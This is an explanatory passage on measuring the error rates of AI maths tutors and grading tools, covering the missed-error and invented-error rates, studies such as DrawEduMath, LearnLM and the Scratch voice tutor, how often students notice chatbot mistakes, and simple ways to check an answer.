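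The tester then compares the tool's verdicts with the teachers' and counts two kinds of failure separately. A missed error is a real mistake that the tool overlooks or approves. An invented error is a fault that the tool finds in correct work. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lists the two separately among chatbot failures. Its example of a missed error is a bot that praises 7 × 8 = 54, and its example of an invented error is a bot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

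The missed-error rate is the number of missed errors divided by the number of attempts that contain a mistake, and the invented-error rate is the number of invented errors divided by the number of correct attempts. Reporting only overall accuracy can make a useless tool look useful. If 70 of 100 attempts are correct, a tool that approves every attempt matches the teachers' marking 70% of the time but never catches a mistake.

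The two rates also affect strong and weak students differently. The table shows results for an imaginary tool that misses 20% of wrong attempts and faults 10% of correct ones, in two classes that each hand in 100 attempts.

| | Class with 30 wrong attempts | Class with 10 wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts flagged | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong attempts approved | 6 | 2 |
| Correct attempts flagged | 7 | 9 |
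| Correct attempts approved | 63 | 81 |
| Share of criticism that is unfounded | 23% | 53% |
| Share of approval that is mistaken | 9% | 2% |

With the same tool, more than half of the criticism in the stronger class is unfounded. So the more often a student is right, the more reason they have to doubt the tool's criticism and the less reason they have to doubt its approval.

A random sample may contain too little wrong work to measure the missed-error rate well. If the tool misses 6 of 30 wrong attempts, the Wilson interval from the previous section runs from about 10% to 37%. The tester can narrow it by adding more wrong attempts, as long as the two rates stay separate, because an overall error rate would depend on how many wrong attempts were added.

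It also helps to record whether the tool correctly identified where the mistake is. A tool that responds "check your last line" when the mistake is in the second line has detected an error but directs the student to the wrong line.

### Eleven models on 2,030 handwritten responses

*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on real pupils' work, much of it wrong. The models all date from 2025 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The pupils' work comes from DrawEduMath, a collection of 2,030 images of handwritten and hand-drawn responses to 188 school maths problems, such as marking x < 5/2 on a number line. The images come from ASSISTments, an online learning platform, and include photographs of paper and drawings made on a screen.

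Teachers described each response and answered questions about it, and the models then answered questions about the same image. About 79% of the questions were about what was on the page, such as how many triangles the student had drawn. Another 8.5% were about whether the work was correct or what was wrong with it, and the rest were about how the student had made the image. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was close enough to the teacher's. Their ratings followed human ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but the scores still contain some marking error.

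All 11 models did worse on responses that contained a mistake, mainly because they described the page less accurately. One possible reason was that the problems pupils got wrong were also harder for a model to read. Lucy and colleagues tested this by fitting the following equation to each model's results:

y = β₀ + β₁s + u + ε

Here y is the model's average score on the descriptive questions about one response, and s is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. The term u adjusts for the problem, β₀ is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. Because u accounts for the difficulty of each problem, β₁ measures the gap between correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. This gap ranged from 5.9 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10.1 for Llama 4 Scout, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of the 11 gaps.

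Another possibility was that pupils who make mistakes also write less neatly. To test this, the lead author chose one correct and one incorrect response to each of 168 problems and redrew all 336 with a digital pen, keeping the original layout. The table shows how much worse each of four models did on the incorrect responses than on the correct ones, before and after the redrawing. The last column comes from a separate analysis of wrong answers to the descriptive questions.

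| Model | Gap on original images (percentage points) | Gap on redrawn images (percentage points) | Wrong descriptions of incorrect work that matched correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31% |

Cleaner images generally raised the scores, but the gap remained for every model. Untidy writing may explain a good part of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and apparently explains none of it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though 336 images are too few for a precise estimate for a single model.

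The last column suggests that models sometimes filled in what a correct pupil would have written. In one problem about mixing paint, a pupil drew 12 squares where correct pupils drew 9, and the model answered 9. Between 29% and 35% of the wrong descriptions fitted this pattern, though some may have been miscounts that happened to match the correct pupils' number. The pattern was especially common when the question assumed something, such as asking how many dots were in an array when the pupil had drawn no array.

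The models did worst on questions about whether the student's work was correct. Lucy and colleagues gave four of the models a teacher's written description of each page along with the image, leaving out pages where the description revealed the answer. The models' scores on these questions improved, but stayed below their scores on other kinds of question without the description. Trouble reading the page therefore explains only part of their difficulty.

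The study also shows why missed and invented errors need separate counts. The part of the solution being asked about was correct in 59% of the 2,274 yes-or-no questions, so a model that always answered "correct" would score 59% without detecting a single mistake. Some of the four models reported errors that were not there, others overlooked real ones, and a few of their scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models from the same company did not tend to make the same kind of error, so a school can't assume that a new version will err in the same way as the old one.

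Lucy and colleagues asked the models for facts about a page and did not collect the feedback a pupil would receive. Models from late 2026 may do much better on the same images.

### When a model corrects the work while reading it

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's copying tests, described earlier, showed that even recent models sometimes correct false sums as they read them. This also happened in a grading system that Yu and colleagues ran for calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the handwritten answers, and a model then marked the typed version. One question asked for the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from above. The top factorises into (x + 2)(x − 3), so the expression simplifies to x + 2 and the limit is 5. One student simplified the expression correctly but then wrote "3 + 2 = 6", and GPT-4.1-mini corrected the sum when it transcribed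 the work.

The researchers had the model transcribe that page three times without telling it to preserve mistakes. The third transcript read "3 + 2 = 5", so a marker working from it would have no reason to deduct a point.

When the researchers added an instruction not to correct errors, the model no longer made the change in repeated runs on this page. It still made unwanted corrections elsewhere, in fewer than 2% of samples. The share may be higher among pages that contain a mistake, since a fully correct page has nothing to correct.

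The habit is hard to remove because it also improves the transcripts. GPT-4.1-mini used the surrounding lines to restore a missing pair of brackets and a faint minus sign, which spared one student an undeserved deduction. On 171 difficult solutions, 84% of its transcripts were good enough for grading, compared with 55% from Mathpix, a more literal transcription program. But when an answer box was blank, the model sometimes made up a whole solution.

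A tester can check for silent corrections by asking the tool to copy out the student's work before judging it, then comparing the copy with the page. If the tool won't show a copy, the audit should include several pages whose only error is one simple arithmetic slip. A tool that solves such problems easily but marks these pages correct may be correcting the errors as it reads.

### Three deployments and what each one counted

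Three reports on AI tutors in real use give error figures of 0.1%, 10.1% and 61.5%. The lowest comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025). LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching, and Eedi is a maths platform used in British schools. In May and June 2025, LearnLM drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Seventeen human tutors supervised it, and they approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw a message.

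LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts. The tutors sent 2,691 of them unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. In a review after the trial, tutors flagged five drafts (0.14%) as factually wrong. One used 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, which the supervising tutor had corrected to 3. Another told a pupil who had chosen "Impossible" that the choice was "Certain".

The count of five is a minimum, because the review covered only the drafts that tutors had changed. If a tutor missed an error during a lesson and approved the draft, nobody counted it. If 1% of the approved drafts contained such an error, there would be about 27 more, and the rate would be 0.9% instead of 0.14%. Rechecking a random sample of approved drafts would have put an upper bound on this number. The count also depends on a narrow definition of error. About a third of the tutors' changes, roughly 310, were meant to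 improve factual or contextual clarity, yet only five drafts counted as inaccurate.

LearnLM also had less to work out than a tool that checks a photographed page, because it did not have to read handwriting or discover that the pupil's first answer was wrong. A session normally began after a pupil chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The platform then gave the model the question, the pupil's choice, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. LearnLM still had to judge what the pupil typed next.

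Liu and colleagues studied chatbots that college teachers had built by writing instructions on the Playlab platform. They analysed 900 conversations from between February 2025 and July 2026, with 35 bots that the teachers had shared with their intended users, who were all adults and mostly students. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure and flagged 91 (10.1%) as containing incorrect content. A conversation received this label if it had at least one instance of false or invented information, a miscalculation or a wrongly marked answer.

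This figure is weak evidence of how well the bots checked students' work. Many of the conversations contained no work to check, because some of the busiest bots answered questions about due dates and course rules. Only four of the 35 bots taught science, technology, engineering or maths. Missed errors and invented errors had separate labels, and each appeared in at most 10% of conversations. The rate at which the bots missed errors can't be calculated without the number of conversations in which a student made a mistake.

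The model's labels for incorrect content are also hard to verify. Liu and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on 45 conversations and found high agreement (0.85 out of 1), but that figure pools all 29 labels. At a rate of 10%, only four or five of the 45 conversations would have contained incorrect content, too few to show how reliably the model detects it.

The highest figure comes from *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), which tested a voice tutor for Scratch, a language in which children program by joining coloured blocks. The tutor was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could hear the child and see the Scratch window. In a November 2025 pilot, one of the researchers put 24 typical mistakes into Scratch projects and talked to the tutor about each one. In December, 23 German children aged 9 to 13 used the tutor during a lesson.

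The researchers classified each spoken reply, which they call a turn. In the pilot, the tutor missed an existing error in 8 of 51 error-related turns (15.7%). In the lessons, it missed one in 371 of 603 (61.5%). In one exchange, a child answered "yes" when asked whether the blocks were nested correctly, and the tutor agreed, although the screen showed they were not.

These are percentages of turns, and several turns can concern the same mistake. Suppose a child makes two mistakes. The tutor catches one immediately and the child fixes it, but the tutor misses the other for the next nine turns. It has missed an error in nine turns out of ten, but only one of the two mistakes. The share of separate mistakes that the children's tutor never caught could therefore be well below 61.5%.

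The 603 turns also include 48 in which the tutor diagnosed an error that did not exist, and the 51 pilot turns include 6. If we assume that no real error was under discussion in those turns, the published counts allow a calculation closer to the audit described above.

| | Pilot | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Error missed, as a share of turns with a real error | 8 of 45 (18%) | 371 of 555 (67%) |
| Error invented, as a share of turns without one | 6 of 79 (8%) | 48 of 615 (8%) |

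The share of missed errors nearly quadrupled between the pilot and the lessons, while the share of invented errors hardly changed. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this difference. The missed-error share also makes the tutor's diagnoses in the pilot look more useful than they were, because the tutor pointed to the wrong place in 18 of the 51 error-related turns.

Several things changed between the pilot and the lessons, so the cause of the difference is unclear. In the pilot, an adult described one mistake at a time into a studio microphone in a quiet room. In the lessons, the children spoke prompts with a median length of six words and often interrupted the tutor. Google had also replaced the model with a newer preview version between the pilot and the lessons. Missed errors ranged from none in one child's session to 82% of error-related turns in another's. The researcher who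 did most of the classifying also taught the classes and ran the pilot, and the study gives no measure of how closely two people's classifications would agree.

Even so, the study gives reason not to test a tutor only with well-described, prepared mistakes. After the pilot, the researchers were worried enough to limit the lesson to about 45 minutes with the tutor, keep a teacher in the room and first show a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong. After the lesson, 9 of the 23 children (39.1%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 59%) agreed that they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct, and 7 said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense.

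The way the tutor spoke gave the children little warning that it might be wrong. The researchers found that 98% of its turns were clearly intelligible and 96% made the next action clear. A buyer who judges a voice tutor by a short demonstration will notice these qualities long before noticing any error the tutor missed.

### Why the three figures do not form a ranking

The error rates for LearnLM, the teachers' bots and the Scratch tutor are based on different kinds of error and different totals. They therefore don't establish that LearnLM is a hundred times more accurate than the teachers' bots, or that the Scratch tutor is six times worse.

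| Source | What counted as an error | Counted out of | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | A factual error flagged among the drafts that tutors had changed | All drafted messages | Human tutors | 5 of 3,617 (0.1%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Any incorrect content | Whole conversations | A language model, checked on 45 conversations | 91 of 900 (10.1%) |
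| Jacobs and colleagues | An existing error that the tutor missed | Error-related turns in lessons | Two researchers, one of whom did most of the work | 371 of 603 (61.5%) |

The same set of chats can produce all three kinds of figure. A tutor might send 20 messages in each of ten conversations, with only two of the 200 messages responding to work that contains a mistake. If it corrects one mistake and praises the other piece of work, it has made an error in one of 200 messages (0.5%), one of ten conversations (10%), and one of two chances to catch a mistake (50%). The last figure is the most useful to a student who wants work checked.

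Converting the published figures to one scale would require the original conversations, and the tasks would still differ. LearnLM had the answer and an explanation of the pupil's misconception. Some of the teachers' bots mainly explained course rules. The Scratch tutor had to combine a child's brief speech with a changing screen. To compare the tools themselves, a tester would have to give each the same student work and apply the same marking rule.

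### Feedback when the model has the correct solution

Some products give the model a correct solution along with the student's work, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, tested this approach on a practice statistics exam held at LMU Munich in January 2024. They gave GPT-4 the questions, the lecturers' solutions, the scoring rules and the answers of 70 students. Two of the researchers found at least one error in 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback (7.0%), counting as an error anything that might confuse a first-year student. GPT-4 is now old, so the rate is only of historical interest, but how the errors arose is still informative.

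Of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback, 137 were on wrong answers (about 11% of all feedback on wrong answers) and 30 were on right ones (about 2.6%). Even with the solution provided, the model made errors about four times as often when the student's answer was wrong. The gap in DrawEduMath was in the same direction, though here an error could be a faulty explanation as well as a faulty verdict.

The supplied solution sometimes caused the error. One exercise asked how much more a household spends on holidays for each extra euro of income, and the lecturers' solution gave 30 cents. Ten students who correctly answered 0.3021 euros received feedback that they were wrong. In another exercise, the model gave 34 students feedback based on an earlier table instead of the one the question used. A further 30 students received faulty feedback because the model treated a yes-or-no variable about having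 children as the number of children. These last two mistakes account for 64 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback, and 13 of the 38 exercises produced no faulty feedback, so a trial with a handful of questions could easily have missed both mistakes.

Yu and colleagues also gave their system reference solutions and detailed marking schemes. Reviewers judged 10.67% of 3,851 evaluations from spring 2025 to be incorrect and another 9.55% to be only acceptable. Besides misreading handwriting, the system tended to invent errors by deducting marks for valid methods that the marking scheme did not list. It also tended to miss errors by being too generous to answers that followed the expected steps but contained false reasoning. The 10.67% figure combines invented and missed errors.

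Neither study marked the same work again without the solution, so they do not show how much the solution helped. They do show that a test of this kind of tool should include correct attempts that use another method or unit, to check whether the tool rejects work just because it differs from the model answer. It should also include wrong attempts laid out like the model answer, to check whether the tool examines the reasoning.

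## Testing whether students notice wrong answers

A tool's error rate has to be read alongside the share of errors that students miss. Students failed to catch about 85% of a chatbot's errors in one of the main experiments and about 8% in another. Both figures can be right because the experiments gave people different tasks.

### Planted errors and finished solutions

In one kind of test, researchers plant errors in a tool and let people learn with it. A chatbot might tell some pupils that the perimeter of a rectangle is its length plus its width. The researchers then record who objects, who looks it up and who gets the next problem wrong. This measures unprompted detection, since nobody asks the pupils whether a particular answer is right. The setup resembles homework, but a pupil who notices the error and does nothing about it looks the same in the data as one who never noticed. The researchers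 also have to correct the false information afterwards.

In the other kind of study, researchers measure prompted detection by showing people finished solutions, some right and some wrong, and asking whether each is correct. They can then count false acceptances and false rejections separately. They need to include right solutions because a student who rejects everything will catch every error. The weakness of this design is that the question warns students that a solution may be wrong, and few students at home are asked after each answer whether they believe it.

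### A statistics lesson with errors in it

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested learners with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics on a site similar to an online course. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and web search throughout. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

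These learners had more help than most students doing homework and, unlike most, were paid for finding mistakes. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to the university's account of the study, Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered the learners' belief that they could do the work.

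The 15% figure counts reports, and some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. The practice scores suggest that most did not, because learners who spotted the error and looked up the right method should have scored about as well as the comparison group. The study was quasi-experimental, so random assignment alone did not make the groups alike, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the errors' effect. Other differences between the groups could still account for some of the gap in scores, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a gap of 30 points or more.

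Interviews and survey answers gave two main reasons why people did not check replies. Some learners checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for someone who knows the subject to save time, but a beginner knows little that a false statement could contradict, and the chatbot may agree with a beginner's misconception. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on a new topic. Li attributes part of this to how fluent and confident chatbots sound. The team later tested shorter and less certain replies in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

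People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report an error. Practice scores fell further among women and people who knew less statistics when they encountered an error. The university's account does not say that these two groups reported fewer errors, but it does say that people who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. Similarly, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to.

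### Engineering students judging four solutions

Deutsch and Oca followed their tests of GPT-5.1, described earlier, with an online survey of engineering students at one university. All 38 who completed it had taken or were taking mechanics, electricity and magnetism, or both. Each saw four multiple-choice questions with GPT-5.1's chosen option and a short rationale. Two of the four solutions were wrong. The students judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Deutsch and Oca told them not to use AI.

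| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (a false acceptance rate of 7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (a false rejection rate of 21.1%), so they were better at catching wrong solutions than at recognising right ones. One sentence in the paper's results section reverses this, describing students as less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. The percentages in that sentence contradict it, and the discussion section describes the result correctly.

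The gap between the false rejection and false acceptance rates comes largely from one question, Electricity 2, which accounted for 12 of the 16 false rejections. On the other correct solution, the false rejection rate was 10.5%, the same as the false acceptance rate on Electricity 1. Two correct and two wrong solutions are too few to tell whether engineering students are generally over-suspicious or whether one question was confusing. The Wilson interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 4% to 16%, and even that is too narrow, because the 76 judgements concern only two solutions.

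Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often did worse. The rank correlation between frequency of use and the number of correct judgements was −0.364 (p = 0.025), where −1 would mean that heavier users always scored lower. For students' confidence in their ability to spot AI errors, the correlation was −0.301 (p = 0.066), which is weaker evidence. With 38 people, the first correlation has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to −0.05, so the true relationship could be strong or close to zero.

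The score itself is a bigger problem. The paper calls it detection accuracy, but it is the number of correct judgements out of four, and in 16 of their 22 mistakes, students rejected a right answer. The published figures don't show whether heavy users scored lower because they accepted more wrong solutions or because they rejected more right ones. This may be why the result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that inexperienced chatbot users reported fewer errors. The findings may also differ because students can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it fails.

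### Harder errors, with a warning

A warning may not be enough to make students notice wrong answers. Although one study found a false acceptance rate of 7.9%, detection was much lower in other studies where students knew they were looking for errors.

*VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes exam questions from a Georgia Tech power engineering course taken mostly by final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students. Students received a ChatGPT solution and had to find, explain and correct its errors. In spring 2025, the solution came from OpenAI's o1 model and contained three errors. Of 30 students, 11 found all three, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. On average, students found 56% of the errors.

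The o1 model's main error was its choice of strategy. In the problem, a load's reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) varied between −36 and 60 units. The designer had to choose an inductor and a switched capacitor that would keep the uncancelled part as small as possible over the whole range. o1 cancelled the reactive power exactly at the two ends of the range, which leaves up to 48 units uncancelled in the middle. Cancelling it exactly at −12 and 36, a quarter and three-quarters of the way along the range, leaves at most 24. Most of o1's arithmetic was correct, so a student who checked the calculations line by line would find little wrong with the design.

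In autumn 2023 the same course had used a similar problem with a solution by GPT-4. The solution contained nearly a dozen errors, many of them crude, including a result that was a thousand times too large. Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors. The comparison is loose because the students and the circuit were different, but it suggests that students may miss a larger share of errors as models improve, because the obvious ones disappear first. Undetected errors can still become less common if models make few enough errors overall. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, solved both circuit problems essentially correctly.

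Students found a similar share of errors in prose. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-written report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors: four false citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that the evidence did not support. Students got credit only if they marked the passage and explained what was wrong with it. On average, students caught 53.9% of the errors. Those who had spent four rounds of coursework evaluating and revising AI drafts caught 61.2%, while the other groups caught 51% to 53%. Students' satisfaction with their work was almost unrelated to how many errors they caught (a correlation of 0.015).

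Finding a fault and explaining it is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, so the 54% and 56% rates can't be compared directly with the engineering survey's 92%. In that survey, a student could have rejected GPT-5.1's answer for a bad reason and still received credit.

### Why detection ranges from 15% to 92%

Li and colleagues' learners were studying statistics when they met the errors, while Deutsch and Oca's students had at least started a course on the kind of physics in the questions. That difference matters because the most common way to check an answer is to compare it with what you already know, and students can't do that with material they haven't learned. All 21 upper secondary students interviewed for *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* described checking this way. One student caught a chatbot reversing two stages of photosynthesis because they had memorised the process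 from a textbook.

Students also tend to turn to AI where they know least. Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Classroom*, observed 45 students at a British medical school over seven case-based sessions in early 2024, when most were using ChatGPT-3.5. The students used chatbots mainly when stuck. A chatbot once wrongly said that a drug's binding was reversible, and the students noticed only because the lecture had covered the correct mechanism. A test on familiar material, such as the engineering survey, may therefore overstate how many errors the same students would catch in chatbot answers to their own questions.

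Students' knowledge helps them notice a wrong answer only if it is correct on the point in question. One of the Georgia Tech students solved the circuit problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was then unsure how to proceed. If students and models tend to make the same mistakes, working the problem independently will sometimes seem to confirm a wrong answer.

The studies also differed in how directly the researchers asked for a judgement. Li and colleagues asked learners to report any problem, but the learners' main task was to get through the lesson. The engineering students' only task was to judge, and they had just answered a question about how good they were at spotting AI errors. People seem to check very little when nobody asks them to judge. Taylor and colleagues rarely saw students compare ChatGPT's answers with another source, although the students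 knew it made mistakes. One student had stopped checking because the answers had matched the lecture slides "pretty much every time". A tutor reviewed all the answers in those sessions, which may have made checking seem less necessary.

Asking people to judge an answer can make them cautious even when it is correct. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), 20 trainee physics teachers wrote down how they would judge a classmate's solution, attempted a problem about the electric field of a charged rod, and then asked a chatbot to solve it. All 20 of the chatbots' solutions were correct, but none of the trainees accepted theirs outright after a first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and four withheld acceptance.

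The trainees had different reasons for withholding judgement. The eight who had solved at least part of the problem could check the signs, units and method. Most of the other 12 could not follow the integration, and one wrote that they could not accept steps they did not understand. That is reasonable, but they would respond the same way to a correct solution, so this kind of caution leads students to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The answer options also affected the result. If the only choices had been "correct" and "incorrect", many of the 16 would probably have chosen "correct".

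The wording of the request can also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital logic circuits and indicated which model was correct, a task which implies that one of them is. No model matched the official solution on the first seven questions, yet students labelled an incorrect response as correct in 68% of their judgements. A student who gives three chatbots the same problem and picks the best reply is in much the same position.

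### How the share of wrong answers changes a sensible judgement

Half of the solutions in the engineering survey were wrong. Someone who expects errors that often should reject an answer on much weaker grounds than someone who meets one occasionally. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the checking of AI work with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to choose one of them. It uses two measures:

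d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

H is the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, and F is their false rejection rate. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling wrong answers from right ones. A negative c means they lean towards rejecting answers, and a positive c towards accepting them. In the engineering survey, H was 92.1% and F was 21.1%, which gives a d′ of 1.41 + 0.80, or about 2.2, and a c of about −0.3. The students could tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well and leaned towards rejection.

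How far a person should lean depends on the odds and the stakes. The best policy is to reject an answer when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes on a right answer ÷ stakes on a wrong one)

The stakes on an answer are what a person gains by judging it correctly (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) plus what they lose by misjudging it. If the stakes are the same for right and wrong answers, β is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 19 (95 ÷ 5) when only 5% are wrong.

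If the engineering students had the same ability, a d′ of 2.2, but used the threshold of 19, they would catch about 41% of wrong answers instead of 92%, and reject fewer than 1% of right ones. This assumes the standard model, with two bell curves of equal width. Students who miss many of a mostly reliable tool's errors are therefore not always careless, although a student who cares far more about missing an error than about rejecting a right answer should set the threshold lower.

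Four questions give only a rough d′, so the 41% is only an illustration. It does suggest that the share of wrong answers could account for a large part of the difference between the studies, though probably not all of it. This effect alone would lower detection to 15% only if students expected fewer than one wrong answer in 100. Li and colleagues' learners were probably also less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect of people new to a subject. No study here gave the same wrong answers to similar students both during a lesson and as a judging task, so the contributions of knowledge, instructions and expectations remain estimates.

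### Undetected errors when a tool is wrong 5% of the time

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If students notice 15% of the errors, they catch 7 or 8 and miss the other 42 or 43. The undetected error rate is 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.25% of all answers, only slightly below the 5% if nobody had checked.

If students rejected answers at the same rates as in the engineering survey, they would reject 46 of the 50 wrong answers and miss 4, an undetected error rate of about 0.4%. But they would also reject 200 of the 950 right answers (21.1%), so only about 19% of the 246 answers they rejected would be wrong. In the survey itself, where half the solutions were wrong, 81% of the rejected solutions were wrong.

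| Tool's error rate | Undetected errors at 15% detection | Undetected errors at the survey's rates | Share of rejected answers that are wrong, at the survey's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 3.9% | 81% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 52% |
| 5% | 4.25% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 0.1% | 4% |

The figures in the last column depend on a false rejection rate that differed greatly between two questions. The 19% would become 32% if students rejected right answers as rarely as they did on Mechanics 2, and 13% if they did so as often as on Electricity 2. Either way, most of the rejected answers would be right. The survey's rates probably also exaggerate how suspicious students would remain of a tool that is usually right, since people tend to relax after repeatedly finding it correct, as the medical student did.

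Whether rejecting an answer helps a student depends on what they do next. Suppose they replace each of the 246 rejected answers with one of their own. Since 200 of the rejected answers were right, they need to be right on more than 81% of those questions to finish with more correct answers than a classmate who accepted everything.

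## Checking an AI answer and what the checking costs

A student who doubts an answer can check it in seconds for some problems, but for others checking takes about as long as solving the problem. This difference largely determines whether a homework helper saves time and how much a student has to know to use it safely.

### Eight checks and the errors they miss

The table lists checks in rough order of the time and knowledge they require.

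| Check | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | In the rectangle problem, the length is greater than the width, so it must be between a quarter and a half of the 56 cm perimeter (14 to 28 cm) | Wrong answers of a plausible size, such as 18 cm |
| Units | An area in cm instead of cm² must be wrong | Wrong amounts in the right unit, such as 2πr² for the area of a circle |
| Substitution | Putting x = 4 into 3x + 2 = 14 makes both sides equal | Missing solutions (3 satisfies x² = 9, but so does −3) and equations that don't match the problem |
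| Special case | Setting a and b to 1 shows that (a + b)² is not a² + b², because 4 is not 2 | Formulas that happen to work for the chosen values (with a = 1 and b = 0, both sides are 1) |
| Reverse operation | Multiplying out a factorisation should give back the original expression | Unfinished work: (x² − 1)(x² + 1) multiplies out to x⁴ − 1, but x² − 1 factorises further |
| Computer algebra | A program with fixed rules solves the same equation | Set-up errors, and any misreading that the student types in |
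| Independent source | A textbook example, an answer key or a teacher gives the same result | Errors in the source; a right answer in a different form may also look wrong |
| Solving again | The student starts from the worksheet without looking at the AI's solution | Mistakes that the student and the tool both make |

Which way of checking is fastest depends on the student and the problem. An answer key takes seconds if it is already open, and a computer algebra program is quick only for someone who knows how to type in the equation.

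The table leaves out asking an AI again because the second answer is often not independent of the first. A model can make the same mistake every time, as the drone question showed. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on how they spot AI errors described some kind of checking. Of those, 70% mentioned another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, and 30% mentioned going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. Using a second company's model is a better test but still a weak one. A student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) treated agreement between AI responses as a form of checking, but several chatbots can be wrong on the same question, as the digital-logic study showed.

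### Two answers that pass a careless check

Suppose a student has to find two numbers whose sum is 61 and whose product is 918, and the tool answers 26 and 35. These add up to 61, so a student who checks only the sum will accept them. Their product is 910, which is within 1% of 918, so an estimate would not reveal the mistake. Comparing the last digits would, because 6 × 5 ends in 0 and 918 ends in 8. But a matching last digit doesn't confirm an answer. The numbers 22 and 39 also add up to 61 and have a product ending in 8, but that product is 858.

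The right answer is 27 and 34, which add up to 61 and have a product of 918. Finding these numbers by algebra means solving x² − 61x + 918 = 0, while checking them takes one addition and one multiplication. A failed check can also help a student correct the answer. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product grows as they move closer together, so a student who multiplies 26 by 35 and gets 910 can try 27 and 34 next.

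The answer to a word problem has to be checked against the wording, because the tool may have set up the wrong equation. In one problem, Ann is three times Ben's age, and in ten years she will be twice his age. The tool calls Ben's age B, writes 3B = 2(B + 10), and answers that Ben is 20 and Ann is 60. Both ages are plausible, 60 is three times 20, and putting 20 into the equation gives 60 on both sides. A computer algebra program would also return 20. But in ten years Ben would be 30 and Ann would be 70, which is not twice 30. The tool forgot to add ten years to Ann's age. The correct equation is 3B + 10 = 2(B + 10), which makes Ben 10 and Ann 30.

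The equation is wrong because it adds ten years to Ben's age but not to Ann's. The student can discover this by checking the answer against the word problem, since in ten years Ann would be 70 and Ben 30, and 70 is not twice 30. The correct equation is 3B + 10 = 2(B + 10), which makes Ben 10 and Ann 30 now, and 20 and 40 in ten years.

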